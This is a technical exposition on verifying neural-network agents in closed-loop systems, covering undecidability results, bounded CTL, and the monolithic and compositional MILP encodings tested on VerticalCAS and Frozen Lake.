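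| Go to line m if c = 0 | p + a + (m − n − 1) · max(0, a − c) | c |

If a is 0, the subnetwork passes its inputs through unchanged. The subnetworks run in parallel, so the network adds their outputs and subtracts the surplus copies of the input. Suppose a program with three instructions is at line 1 with counters 1 and 0, and line 1 adds 1 to the second counter. The subnetwork for line 1 outputs (2, 1, 1), and the other two each output the unchanged input, (1, 1, 0). The sum is (4, 3, 1). Subtracting the input twice gives (2, 1, 1), which is the correct next configuration.

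Longer programs need wider layers, but the number of layers stays at six. Schilling and Zimmermann also show that one hidden layer is enough if the network has more inputs and outputs, though this network takes seven steps to do what the original does in one. Akintunde and colleagues had already observed that the environment could be trivial, so the advance is in how small and regular the network can be. Schilling and Zimmermann describe the value of their encoding as "mainly pedagogical", given Hyötyniemi's earlier work on recurrent networks.

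Bournez and colleagues restrict the width instead, and show that the problem remains undecidable for networks with at most four units in any hidden layer. The problem is undecidable even for a single fixed network. They build one that simulates a universal Turing machine, and no algorithm can tell, for every starting point, whether that network will reach a given region.

### Violations are easier than proofs

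An undecidable problem can still be semi-decidable, meaning that some algorithm always finishes when the answer is "yes" but may run forever when the answer is "no". For a single starting state, the algorithm runs the system and checks whether it reaches the target. A region of starting states contains infinitely many cases, but a ReLU network maps a region bounded by linear constraints to a finite number of such regions. If the environment does the same, an algorithm can compute exactly which states are reachable after each step and compare them with the target.

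Schilling and Zimmermann prove semi-decidability for a larger class of environments. They represent each real number by its infinite string of binary digits. A finite automaton, which has a fixed number of internal states, reads the digits of the inputs and outputs side by side and accepts them if the outputs are correct. Earlier work had shown that such automata can describe ReLU networks. If an automaton can also describe the environment, it can be combined with the network's automaton for any number of steps, and an algorithm can check whether the combined automaton accepts anything. The class of environments includes those that switch between several linear modes, such as models of adaptive cruise control.

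A verifier that keeps searching will therefore eventually find any violation that exists, but if the system is safe, the search may never end. The same is true of solving one MILP for k = 1, another for k = 2 and so on when the agent and environment are piecewise-linear.

### Finite precision

All these proofs assume numbers of unlimited size or precision, which no computer has. A closed-loop system simulated on real hardware has finitely many states. If each state has one successor, the system must eventually repeat a state, and from then on it cycles. An algorithm can follow each starting state until this happens, so in theory the problem is decidable for such a system.

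In practice this helps very little. A simple implementation of VerticalCAS might store its state as three 32-bit numbers and one of nine advisories, which allows up to 9 × 2^96 states, or about 7 × 10^29. Checking them all at a billion per second would take more than 20 trillion years. Any usable method has to treat large sets of states together, usually by reasoning about real numbers, and the undecidability proofs apply to that kind of model.

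A better version of the objection is that the hard cases are too sensitive to rounding errors to occur. A standard 64-bit number holds about 16 decimal digits, so L and R could store only about 16 cells each. The number 0.1 has no exact binary representation, so rounding errors appear as soon as the tape is not blank. Each time the machine reads a new cell from L or R, it multiplies that number's existing error by ten. After about 16 moves in the same direction, the digits are meaningless. Bournez and colleagues make a similar observation about their own construction, in which each move multiplies errors by four. They believe, but have not proved, that the hardest cases disappear for networks that never increase the distance between two states. A controller that steers a system towards a target often behaves this way near the target.

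Schilling and Zimmermann's counters are far less fragile. The 64-bit format represents every whole number up to 2^53 exactly, so their network would run correctly until some value passed nine quadrillion. A program can do a great deal before then, and there is no known general shortcut for predicting the outcome. Limiting the numbers inside the network does not remove the difficulty if the system has other storage. According to *A provably stable neural network Turing Machine* (2020), Chung and Siegelmann showed that a recurrent network with bounded units is still Turing-complete if it keeps the tape in a memory that can grow.

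Accepting an approximate answer does not make the problem decidable. Bournez and colleagues prove that, without a time limit, no algorithm can always estimate a network's worst-case output to within an error of less than one quarter. Their proof allows for error in the answer, but it does not cover noise in the system itself, which would spoil the stored digits.

### Proofs for particular systems

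Undecidability rules out a method that settles every case, but many individual cases are easy. Consider this two-counter program:

- Line 0: add 1 to the first counter.
- Line 1: if the second counter is 0, go to line 0.
- Line 2: stop.

The program's configurations, written as (line number, first counter, second counter), are (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0) and so on. The first counter keeps growing, so the search for a fixed point never ends. But we can still tell that the program never stops, because the second counter starts at 0 and no instruction changes it, so line 1 always jumps back. A fact that holds at the start and that every step preserves, such as the second counter being 0, is called an invariant. Hosseini and colleagues search for invariants automatically.

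No such search can succeed on every safe system. If a sound method could eventually prove every safe system safe, running it alongside the step-by-step search for violations would decide every case, since one of the two would always finish. The problem is undecidable, so every sound method must run forever or give up on some safe systems.

For the same reason, no general formula gives the number of steps that are enough to check. If one could compute, from any system's description, a number of steps within which the first violation, if any, must occur, checking that many steps would decide the problem. Engineers therefore have to choose k on other grounds, such as how long the task lasts.

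### What the bound changes

With a limit of k steps, the question becomes whether the Turing machine halts within k moves, which we can decide by running it. The question is still decidable when the starting tape is unknown, because in k moves the head can visit only the nearest k cells on either side. Only finitely many digits of L and R therefore matter, even though the set of possible tapes is infinite.

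The same reasoning applies to networks. Sälzer and Lange (2021) point out in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* that fixing each ReLU as on or off leaves an ordinary linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time. If each of the k steps involves n on-off choices, there are at most 2^(nk) linear programs to solve, and the system can violate the requirement exactly when at least one of them has a solution. For the pendulum in the previous section, eight steps involve 1,968 binary variables, so this number has almost 600 digits, but it is finite, which is all that decidability requires. Without a limit on k, there are infinitely many programs to solve.

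Hosseini and colleagues use the same principle to show that the problem is decidable for agents with memory. The number of variables needed to describe the reachable states grows linearly with the number of steps, and any bounded requirement is a finite combination of conditions at particular steps.

Bournez and colleagues show that the problem's difficulty depends strongly on the time limit, k. For networks of width four, the bounded problem is NP-complete if the input size grows in proportion to k. If k is instead written in binary, so that a limit of a million adds only 20 digits to the input, the problem is NEXP-complete, which is provably harder. Without a time limit, it is undecidable.

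These bounded results hold for box-shaped regions of starting states, the form that verification questions usually take. Most points in such a region do not encode a valid tape, and a continuous function can convert them all into valid tapes only by mapping them all to the same one. Bournez and colleagues' network therefore uses one number as a warning flag. The number starts at 0 and rises permanently if the machine ever reads a digit other than 1 or 3. The target region contains only states in which the number is still 0.

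How much a time limit leaves unverified depends on the task. In the VerticalCAS example, the aircraft were 25 seconds from losing their horizontal separation, so 25 steps would cover the whole approach. For a pendulum that has to stay upright indefinitely, any limit would leave later steps unchecked.

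## Bounded branching-time properties and their two encodings, 2020

In the systems NSVerify could handle in 2018, each action had exactly one outcome, so each starting state had only one possible future. In 2020, Akintunde and colleagues extended the MILP method to environments where an action can have several outcomes, so the possible futures form a tree. They defined a logic that distinguishes "on all paths" from "on some path" within a fixed number of steps, and gave two ways to translate it into MILPs. The monolithic encoding produces one program for the whole tree, while the compositional encoding produces a set of smaller programs that can be solved in parallel.

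### An agent in an unpredictable environment

A state in this model is a list of real numbers. As in 2018, the agent has no memory, so it is a function, prot, from states to actions. The environment is a function, t, from a state and an action to a set of possible next states. The set I contains the permitted starting states. For a MILP to describe the system, prot must be a piecewise-linear combination of ReLU networks, t must be piecewise-linear with at most b possible next states, and linear constraints must define I.

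Akintunde and colleagues justify the multiple outcomes by partial observability, since an agent that sees only part of its environment cannot predict exactly what an action will do. In their definition, however, the agent's network receives the whole state. Anything hidden from the agent, such as how hard a pilot will pull on the controls, appears only as a choice among outcomes. The outcomes have no probabilities, so one that almost never occurs counts as much as the usual one.

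A small example is Frozen Lake, a standard test problem for learning agents. The agent crosses a grid of nine icy tiles, numbered from left to right and top to bottom. It starts on tile 1 and has to reach tile 9. Tiles 3 and 7 are holes. Because the ice is slippery, the agent may slide in the direction it chose or in either perpendicular direction. The table shows one possible policy, assuming that an agent that slides into the edge stays where it is.

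| Tile | Direction chosen | Possible next tiles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | down | 1, 2, 4 |
| 2 | left | 1, 2, 5 |
| 4 | up | 1, 4, 5 |
| 5 | right | 2, 6, 8 |
| 6 | down | 5, 6, 9 |
| 8 | right | 5, 8, 9 |
| 9 (goal) | down | 8, 9 |

On tile 2, next to a hole, the agent heads left. It may slip up or down, but never right into the hole.

The branching factor is three, but tile 9 has only two possible next tiles. Both encodings need exactly b outcomes for every state, given by the functions t₁ to t_b. Akintunde and colleagues fill the gaps with dummy states marked as invalid, and add "the state is valid" to every condition in the requirement. This is incorrect for "on all paths" requirements, because a dummy state then counts as a violation. Letting two of the functions return the same state fixes this. On tile 9, for example, sliding down and sliding right both leave the agent where it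 is. The VerticalCAS model already works this way, because all three accelerations are zero once the pilot complies with the advice.

### Bounded CTL

The requirements are formulas in a bounded version of computation tree logic (CTL), a logic for branching futures. The simplest formula, an atom, compares a weighted sum of the state's numbers with a constant, as in h > 100. In Frozen Lake, the state has nine numbers, 1 for the agent's tile and 0 for each of the others, so the atom x₉ > 0.9 means the agent is at the goal. Formulas combine atoms with "and", "or" and the two temporal operators from the first section. AX^k φ requires φ to hold after k steps on all paths, and EX^k φ requires it to hold after k steps on at least one path.

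A system satisfies a formula if the formula holds in every permitted starting state. EX^k φ therefore requires a suitable path from each of these states.

Applying the one-step operator AX k times gives AX^k, and the same goes for EX. The operators can also be mixed. AX EX safe, for example, means that whatever happens in the first step, a safe outcome is still possible in the second. Other useful requirements are combinations of single steps:

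| Requirement | Definition | Example in Frozen Lake, from tile 1 |
|---|---|---|
| AG^k φ: φ at every step up to k, on all paths | AX φ and AX^2 φ and … and AX^k φ | Avoiding the holes: true for every k |
| EF^k φ: φ at some step up to k, on some path | EX φ or EX^2 φ or … or EX^k φ | Reaching the goal: true if k is at least 4 |
| EG^k φ: φ at every step up to k, on some path | EX (φ and EG^(k−1) φ) | Staying on tile 1: true for every k |
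| AF^k φ: φ at some step up to k, on all paths | AX (φ or AF^(k−1) φ) | Reaching the goal: false for every k |

For k = 1, EG is the same as EX and AF is the same as AX. The last two rows of the table are connected because the agent may keep sliding left into the edge and never leave tile 1, so no number of steps guarantees that it reaches the goal.

EG^k needs a nested definition because all its steps must lie on the same path. Suppose there are only two paths, one safe only at the first step and the other safe only at the second. Then EX safe and EX^2 safe are both true, although no path is safe at both steps.

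The bounded "until" operator, E(φ U^k ψ), requires a path on which ψ holds within k steps and φ holds at every step before that:

E(φ U^1 ψ) = ψ or (φ and EX ψ)

E(φ U^k ψ) = ψ or (φ and EX E(φ U^(k−1) ψ))

For example, the agent can reach the goal within four steps without touching tile 2, by going through tiles 4, 5 and 6. Replacing EX with AX gives the version for all paths. "Until" includes the starting state, whereas the four requirements in the table begin at the first step after it. An aircraft that starts in danger and is safe from the first step on therefore satisfies AG^k safe.

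The VerticalCAS experiments check AX^k safe, which concerns only the state after exactly k steps. Showing that the ownship is safe throughout the first ten seconds takes ten such checks or one check of AG^10 safe.

The group later generalised AX and EX to operators that express what a set of agents can bring about. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (2024) applies bounded CTL to systems with arbitrarily many agents built from the same template. In the linear-time logic that Hosseini and colleagues use, a formula describes a single path, so it cannot mix "all paths" and "some path" as bounded CTL can.

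### Real-time logic and bounded model checking

Emerson, Mok and colleagues (1990) introduced the step-bounded operators in *Quantitative Temporal Reasoning*, as part of a logic called real-time CTL. Ordinary CTL can require that every request eventually receives a response, and real-time CTL can also require that the response comes within a set number of steps, such as five. The model checker NuSMV supports operators with a minimum and a maximum number of steps, as described in its manual page *Real Time CTL Specifications and Computations*. Real-time CTL also keeps the unbounded operators of CTL, but Akintunde and colleagues drop them because unbounded operators make verification undecidable for closed-loop systems.

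The argument for looking only a few steps ahead comes from bounded model checking, which Biere, Cimatti and colleagues introduced in 1999 in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*. Earlier tools for verifying digital circuits built a representation of every reachable state, which could outgrow the computer's memory. Bounded model checking instead constructs a Boolean formula that has a solution exactly when a counterexample of length k exists. If a solver finds none, the tool increases k and tries again.

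Biere, Cimatti and colleagues (2003) give an example in a survey, *Bounded Model Checking*. Two processes share a resource, and each has a bit that is 1 while it uses the resource. Both bits start at 0, and they must never be 1 at the same time. In the correct design, the state can change from 00 to 01 or 10 and back. A fault adds a change from 10 to 11. For k = 2, the formula requires that the first state is 00, that the system allows each of the two changes in the sequence, and that at least one of the three states is 11. The sequence 00, 10, 11 is a solution. No solution exists for k = 1, so this counterexample is the shortest and the easiest to understand.

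The survey also compares the method with older tools on industrial designs. IBM tested 13 designs with known bugs that took 5 to 38 steps to appear. A Boolean solver released in 2001 found all 13, while IBM's own model checker found at most ten. Intel's bounded model checker solved all 14 problems that needed at most 37 steps and none of the three that needed 40 or more. In Compaq's tests on a microprocessor, the bounded method was more than 700 times as fast as the older one at 25 steps, but only about four times as fast at 144.

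These results show that many real bugs are shallow and that the bounded method finds them quickly, but not that most bugs are shallow, because a sample of known bugs leaves out any that were too deep to find. The results also concern circuits, whose steps are clock cycles. Akintunde and colleagues cite this experience as a reason to expect shallow bugs in neural agents too, but an agent's steps may be seconds of flight, and there is little comparable evidence about how deep agents' bugs are. The method has clearly succeeded in hardware. The citation for a 2018 award to its inventors, reproduced in lecture slides from TU Graz (2024), credits it with making model checkers a standard tool for hardware verification.

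In bounded model checking, the requirement usually has no time limit, so finding no counterexample within k steps does not prove that the requirement holds. For a finite circuit, some k is large enough to make the search conclusive, but computing that k is often impractical. In bounded CTL, the time limit is part of the requirement, so the requirement holds if the search finds no violation.

### From a requirement to a search

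To verify a requirement, the algorithm searches for a starting state in which its negation holds. It first moves the negation inwards until it reaches the atoms:

| Negated formula | Equivalent formula |
|---|---|
| not (φ and ψ) | (not φ) or (not ψ) |
| not (φ or ψ) | (not φ) and (not ψ) |
| not AX φ | EX (not φ) |
| not EX φ | AX (not φ) |
| not (h > 100) | h ≤ 100 |
| not (h < −100) | h ≥ −100 |

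In the VerticalCAS experiments, the requirement for three steps is AX^3 (h > 100 or h < −100). Its negation is EX^3 (h ≤ 100 and h ≥ −100), which means some path leads into the unsafe band after three steps. The algorithm combines this negation with the constraints on the starting state, which in the example from the first section are −133 ≤ h ≤ −129, ḣ = −22.5, τ = 25 and a previous advisory of "Clear of Conflict". It then translates the combined formula into one or more MILPs, and the requirement fails if any of them has a solution.

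Atoms must be strict inequalities because the procedure negates them, and MILP solvers accept ≤, ≥ and = but not < or >. For example, negating h > 100 gives h ≤ 100, whereas negating h ≥ 100 would give the unsupported constraint h < 100. The algorithm adds the constraints on the starting states without negating them, so these must not be strict.

Akintunde and colleagues suggest replacing a requirement such as h ≥ 100 with h > 100 − ε, for a small positive ε. They say this sacrifices completeness. By the definitions used here, it sacrifices soundness, because the new requirement is slightly weaker and the method could miss a violation in which h is just below 100. Using h > 100 would be safer, since the only possible error would be a false alarm when h is exactly 100.

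### One program or many

Both encodings use constraints C_i(x, y), which require y to be the i-th possible next state after x. These constraints encode the agent's network, which computes the action from x, and the environment's i-th response to that action.

The monolithic encoding turns a formula about a state x into a single program by the following rules:

- **Atom:** apply the inequality to x.
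- **φ and ψ:** include the constraints for both.
- **φ or ψ:** add a binary variable δ. The constraints for φ apply if δ = 1, and those for ψ apply if δ = 0.
- **EX φ:** add b binary variables that sum to 1. If the i-th variable is 1, C_i(x, y) applies. Include the constraints for φ once, applied to y.
- **AX φ:** include C_1(x, y₁) to C_b(x, y_b) together, with a separate copy of the constraints for φ for each of the b next states.

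The binary variables switch constraints on and off through either the big-M method or indicator constraints. EX φ needs only one copy of the constraints for φ because y stands for whichever next state the solver chooses. AX φ requires φ to hold in all b next states, so the encoding repeats the constraints for φ b times.

The compositional encoding creates a separate program for each combination of these choices instead of leaving them to the solver. The formula holds in some state exactly when at least one of the programs has a solution. In the table, m and n are the numbers of programs for φ and ψ.

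| Formula | Programs in the set | Number of programs |
|---|---|---|
| Atom | one program with the inequality | 1 |
| φ and ψ | every program for φ joined to every program for ψ | m · n |
| φ or ψ | all the programs for φ and all those for ψ | m + n |
| EX φ | every program for φ joined to C_i, for each i from 1 to b | b · m |
| AX φ | C_1 to C_b together, with every way of choosing a program for φ for each next state | m^b |

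The programs still contain binary variables for the network's hidden units, but none for the path. The programs are independent, so several processors can solve them in parallel, and the search can stop as soon as one is found to have a solution. To prove that the requirement holds, the solver must show that no program has a solution.

Akintunde and colleagues prove both encodings correct by induction on the structure of the formula. They first prove the case for atoms, then show that each rule preserves correctness.

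### What determines the size

The size of the search depends mainly on which temporal operators remain after the formula is negated. Negation swaps AX and EX, so to verify AX^k safe, the algorithm searches for EX^k unsafe. The monolithic program then contains b copies of the building block for each step, or k · b in total. The compositional set has b^k programs, one for each path, and each contains k copies. With b = 3 and k = 10, the monolithic encoding produces one program with 30 copies, and the compositional encoding produces 59,049 programs with ten copies each.

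To verify EX^k safe, the algorithm searches for AX^k unsafe, which requires encoding the whole tree in one program. Both encodings then produce the same program, with b + b^2 + … + b^k copies of the agent's network. With three outcomes per step (b = 3) and ten steps (k = 10), the program contains 88,572 copies.

Requirements that mix the operators can be large in both encodings. The following table gives the sizes for four steps and three outcomes.

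| Requirement | Formula to search for | Copies in the monolithic program | Compositional programs | Copies in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AX^4 safe | EX^4 unsafe | 12 | 81 | 4 |
| EX^4 safe | AX^4 unsafe | 120 | 1 | 120 |
| AX^2 EX^2 safe | EX^2 AX^2 unsafe | 18 | 9 | 14 |
| EX AX EX AX safe | AX EX AX EX unsafe | 48 | 531,441 | 24 |

The third requirement, a natural one, is that wherever the system is after two steps, it can still be safe two steps later. The number of compositional programs grows exponentially with the length of the first part of this requirement, and the size of every program, monolithic or compositional, grows exponentially with the length of the second.

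When EX and AX alternate, the compositional set grows far faster than exponentially with the number of steps, because AX raises the number of programs to the power b. Two more steps in the same pattern would take the last requirement from 531,441 programs to about 4 × 10^18. Akintunde and colleagues describe the growth as exponential, which is correct for EX alone.

Equivalent formulas can also have programs of very different sizes. The negation of AG^10 safe is EX unsafe or EX^2 unsafe or … or EX^10 unsafe. A direct translation starts each of the ten parts again from the first step, so the monolithic program contains 165 copies. If the requirement is written as AX (safe and AX (safe and …)), the parts share their early steps and the program contains 30 copies. Akintunde and colleagues rewrote their Frozen Lake requirements in this way.

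In the 2020 experiments, the monolithic program for VerticalCAS was much smaller than k · b copies would have made it. For six steps, it had 22,116 constraints, while the largest compositional program had 21,198. The agent's action does not depend on the outcome that follows it, so one encoding of the networks per step is enough for all three accelerations. The tool seems to have done this, because each additional step added about 3,780 constraints, and nine networks of 100 hidden units, with four constraints per unit, account for 3,600 of them.

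The compositional set causes a different practical problem, because generating all its programs before solving any takes exponential memory and leaves the processors idle. The 2021 version of the tool therefore generates the programs one at a time and passes each to the next free processor. It also immediately discards any program whose variable bounds rule out a solution, such as one that requires h ≥ −100 when h must lie between −116 and −112. This version of the compositional encoding does not support AX in the search, so it cannot verify "on some path" requirements. The monolithic encoding can, but all the experiments published with these encodings in 2020 and 2021 concern "on all paths" requirements. Imperial College London distributes the tool, originally named NANESVerify, as VenMAS-ND.

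Verifying AG^k safe is coNP-complete, so a violation is easy to check when given as a starting state and a single path. The problem was already coNP-complete when each action had only one outcome, so branching multiplies the number of paths but does not put the problem in a harder class.

Verifying agents against full bounded CTL is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory. The proof encodes statements about true-or-false variables, such as "for every p there is a q such that exactly one of them is true". The environment sets the variables one at a time, with two possible outcomes for each. AX expresses "for every" and EX "there is", while the agent's network counts how many of the statement's clauses are true. The best known upper bound is coNExpTime, which allows exponential time to confirm a violation. In their follow-up paper on the more general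 logic, Akintunde and colleagues left open whether the lower bound is the exact complexity.

### A violation in three steps

In the VerticalCAS counterexample from the first section, the ownship starts with a climb rate of −22.5 ft/s and the advice is CL1500 for three seconds. A single formula gives the result for every permitted starting altitude and every sequence of accelerations. If a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the accelerations in the three seconds, each of them g/4, 7g/24 or g/3, applying the equations of motion three times gives:

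h₃ = h₀ − 3ḣ₀ − 2.5a₁ − 1.5a₂ − 0.5a₃

The first acceleration counts five times as much as the third because it affects the climb rate for longer. With ḣ₀ = −22.5, the term −3ḣ₀ adds 67.5 feet. If the pilot chooses g/4 (8.05 ft/s²) every time, the other terms subtract 36.225 feet, so h rises by 31.275 feet. The result depends on the starting state:

| h at the start (ft) | h after three seconds (ft) | Outcome |
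|---|---|---|
| −129 | −97.725 | unsafe |
| −131.275 | −100 | unsafe, because h must be below −100 |
| −133 | −101.725 | safe |

Values from −131.275 to −129, more than half of the permitted range, therefore lead to a violation. The solver needs to find only one such state, and it returned −129, the end of the range. The 2021 paper gives the final altitude as −97.725, which matches the equations exactly. The 2020 paper gives −97.719 for the same case, a difference too small to affect the outcome.

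The compositional set for this requirement has 27 programs, one for each sequence of three accelerations. Assuming that the advice is CL1500 on every path, four of them have a solution:

| First second | Second second | Third second | h after three seconds, from −129 (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| g/4 | g/4 | g/4 | −97.73 |
| g/4 | g/4 | 7g/24 | −98.40 |
| g/4 | g/4 | g/3 | −99.07 |
| g/4 | 7g/24 | g/4 | −99.74 |

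The other 23 sequences keep the ownship clear from every permitted starting state. In the 2020 experiments, the first program the tool tried often had a solution, so the tool could stop at once. In the monolithic program, the solver chooses one of the three accelerations at each step by setting that acceleration's binary variable to 1.

A pilot who chooses g/3 every time reduces the descent more quickly, and h rises by only 19.2 feet. It goes from −129 feet to −109.8, or from −133 feet to −113.8, so this path is safe from every permitted starting state. If the advice stays the same throughout, EX^3 safe holds and AX^3 safe fails. Confirming the advice requires running the networks on the states along each path.

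## One aircraft and the cost of an exact answer, 2020 to 2022

In their 2020 conference paper, Akintunde and colleagues tested both encodings on a single aircraft and found the compositional one faster. They then improved the tool, VenMAS, and repeated the tests for a journal version, which appeared online in November 2021 and in print in April 2022. In the repeated tests, the monolithic encoding was usually faster.

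### Complexity

As the previous section noted, verifying bounded safety is coNP-complete, while verifying full bounded CTL is PSPACE-hard and in coNEXPTIME.

A violation of bounded safety always has a short proof. Its starting state consists of real numbers, which might need infinitely many digits, but a MILP that has a solution always has one with polynomially many digits. This result assumes that the size of the input grows in proportion to k. The problem is coNP-hard even for a single step, because it includes the question Katz and colleagues studied of whether any input in a region leads a network to a given output.

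Akintunde and colleagues prove that verification against full bounded CTL is PSPACE-hard by translating quantified Boolean formulas into an agent, an environment and a requirement. Deciding whether such a formula is true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

In the earlier example, "for every p there is a q such that exactly one of them is true", the condition can be written as two clauses, "p or q" and "not p or not q". The system's state has three numbers: p, q and a count of the true clauses. All three start at −1, meaning "not yet set". At each step, the agent's network picks the first unset variable, and the environment sets it. Once both variables have values, the network counts the true clauses and the environment stores the count.

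Two layers of ReLUs are enough to find the first unset variable. If a_i is the value of variable i, the network can compute:

b_i = max(0, −a_i)

c_i = max(0, b_i − b_1 − … − b_(i−1))

Here b_i is 1 if variable i is unset, and c_i is 1 only for the first unset variable. After three steps, the system is in one of four states:

| p | q | p or q | not p or not q | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | false | true | 1 |
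| 0 | 1 | true | true | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | true | true | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | true | false | 1 |

The requirement is AX EX AX (count > 1.5). It holds because, for either value of p, some value of q makes both clauses true. EX AX AX (count > 1.5) fails because no single value of p makes both clauses true for every value of q.

With m variables, the tree has 2^m leaves, although the system's description grows only polynomially. The proof uses a single starting state, so the difficulty comes from the branching and not from the infinitely many possible starting states.

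For a single starting state, polynomial memory is also enough, because an algorithm can explore the tree one path at a time and store only the current path. With a region of starting states, every violation might begin in a state that takes exponentially many digits to write down, and Akintunde and colleagues do not rule this out. Their coNEXPTIME upper bound comes from the monolithic program, which can be exponentially large if the search includes AX.

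All their experiments concern "on all paths" requirements, which belong to the easier coNP problem. Even for these, the worst case is a poor guide to how long a particular system takes to verify, and running times range from a fraction of a second to more than an hour.

### Frozen Lake

For the journal version, Akintunde and colleagues used a desktop computer with a 4.2 GHz Intel Core i7-7700K processor and 16 GB of memory. They used Gurobi 9.1 as the solver, with a limit of one hour per question. They ran the compositional search both sequentially, with one worker process, and in parallel, with eight by default.

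The Frozen Lake agent learned by trial and error, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. Its network has two hidden layers of 32 units. VenMAS proved that the agent avoids both holes for ten steps, no matter how it slips. It also showed that, for every k up to ten, the agent cannot guarantee that it will avoid the holes and be at the goal after k steps. The compositional times in the table are for the sequential search.

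| Steps | Safety, monolithic (s) | Safety, compositional (s) | Goal, monolithic (s) | Goal, compositional (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.67 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 241 | 1.16 | 2.75 | 0.29 |
| 7 | 915 | 3.37 | 8.61 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 3,476 | 10.3 | 8.70 | 0.35 |
| 9 | over 3,600 | 32.5 | 5.29 | 0.36 |
| 10 | over 3,600 | 111 | 31.0 | 0.38 |

The monolithic encoding was slow to prove safety because its bounds were loose. If the agent is on tile 5 and heads down, it may land on tile 4, 6 or 8. In the compositional encoding, each program follows one path, so it contains the exact next state, such as tile 8. The network then has a single known input, which fixes every hidden unit as on or off. VenMAS could discard all the programs using their bounds, without calling the solver.

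The monolithic program must cover all three outcomes with one set of variables. The numbers for tiles 4, 6 and 8 can each range from 0 to 1, and the other six are 0. These bounds also allow the agent to be on all three tiles at once, on none of them, or half on one and half on another. When VenMAS carries these wide bounds through the network, many hidden units could be on or off, and the possible scores for the four directions may overlap. The agent then seems able to choose any direction, including one that leads into a hole. Only branching on the binary variables can rule that out, and each further step widens the bounds again.

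No agent could guarantee reaching the goal, however well it learned, because it may keep sliding into the edge whatever direction it chooses on tile 1. These results therefore measure only how quickly VenMAS finds a counterexample.

Frozen Lake does not need MILP. The agent has only nine possible positions, so running its network once for each tile reveals every possible move. An ordinary model checker could then determine whether the agent is safe over any number of steps. The example is useful for testing the tool, but the method is meant for systems with infinitely many states.

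### VerticalCAS

The order reversed for VerticalCAS. The table gives the times for a starting climb rate of −19.5 ft/s. When it starts at that rate, the ownship stays clear of the intruder at every step.

| Steps | Monolithic (s) | Compositional, sequential (s) | Paths (3^k) | Compositional time per path (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 243 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 1.63 | 729 | 2.2 |
| 7 | 0.19 | 4.76 | 2,187 | 2.2 |
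| 8 | 0.22 | 14.67 | 6,561 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 47.51 | 19,683 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 169.57 | 59,049 | 2.9 |

The compositional time roughly triples with each step, as expected with a branching factor of three. Using eight workers did not help, and the parallel search took 171.53 seconds for ten steps. VenMAS again discarded every program based on its bounds, so it spent the time generating programs and the workers had none to solve.

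Much of that time was probably avoidable. If the advice stays at CL1500, even the slowest pilot complies with it after six seconds. From then on, the three possible next states are identical, but the encoding still creates a separate program for each. There are at most 3^6 = 729 different paths, so about 99% of the 59,049 programs for ten steps are duplicates.

The monolithic program was fast because its bounds stayed tight. A lower acceleration always leaves the ownship lower, so as long as the advice is the same on every path, the aircraft can reach the extreme altitudes that interval arithmetic computes. For example, from a starting range of four feet, the possible values of h after three seconds of CL1500 span only 16 feet. The three outcomes are close together, unlike the tiles of Frozen Lake, so the range that covers them includes little else.

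For the networks, VenMAS uses symbolic interval propagation, which bounds each unit by linear expressions in the network's inputs instead of by fixed numbers. In the earlier example, the two hidden units are y₁ = max(0, x − 1) and y₂ = x + 2, with x between −1 and 3. Here y₁ lies between (x − 1)/2 and (x + 1)/2, so the output r = y₂ − 2y₁ lies between 1 and 3. This is its true range, whereas interval arithmetic gives −3 to 5.

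Tight bounds also make the program smaller. VerticalCAS has nine networks, but if the bounds show that the previous advisory was "Clear of Conflict", VenMAS includes only the network for that advisory. If that network can produce only one advisory, the range of accelerations is known exactly, which keeps the bounds on the next state tight.

### Steeper descents

Akintunde and colleagues tested 12 starting climb rates, from −19.5 to −43.5 ft/s, for one to ten steps each. For the seven rates down to −37.5, a simple calculation reproduces the results. It assumes that the intruder starts 129 feet below the ownship, the advice is CL1500 throughout, and the pilot always accelerates at g/4. Until the pilot complies, the relative altitude after k seconds is:

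h_k = −129 − kḣ₀ − 4.025k²

After that, the ownship keeps its climb rate.

| Starting climb rate (ft/s) | Closest h at any step (ft) | Unsafe after |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | −106.1 | never |
| −22.5 | −97.7 | 3 seconds |
| −25.5 | −88.7 | 2 to 4 seconds |
| −28.5 | −79.4 | 2 to 5 seconds |
| −31.5 | −67.4 | 2 to 6 seconds |
| −34.5 | −55.4 | 1 to 7 seconds |
| −37.5 | −42.1 | 1 to 8 seconds |

In each of these cases, the monolithic encoding took less than three seconds. Beyond −37.5, some questions suddenly became much harder:

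| Starting climb rate (ft/s) | Steps | Monolithic (s) | Compositional, sequential (s) | Compositional, parallel (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −39.0 | 8 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| −39.0 | 9 | 228 | 170 | 98 |
| −39.0 | 10 | 68 | 987 | 563 |
| −39.5 | 9 | 65 | 295 | 153 |
| −39.5 | 10 | 1,302 | 1,855 | 1,109 |
| −40.0 | 9 | 122 | 464 | 256 |
| −40.0 | 10 | 1,761 | 3,184 | 2,167 |
| −40.5 | 9 | 59 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
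| −40.5 | 10 | 1,552 | over 3,600 | 3,435 |
| −43.5 | 9 | 8.4 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| −43.5 | 10 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 |

At −39.0, the monolithic running time rose more than 400-fold between eight and nine steps, then fell at ten. Running times for short bounds are therefore a poor predictor of the time needed for one more step.

Akintunde and colleagues suggest that these starting states lie near the boundary between safe and unsafe ones, and that the uncertainty loosens the bounds. Being near the boundary cannot loosen the bounds by itself, because VenMAS computes them forwards from the starting states without using the requirement. A more likely cause is uncertainty about the advice. If a network could produce either of two advisories, the program must include two networks at the next step and a wider range of accelerations, which widens the range of possible altitudes. The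 wider range matters most when the true altitudes end up close to −100 feet, because even slightly loose bounds then overlap the unsafe band.

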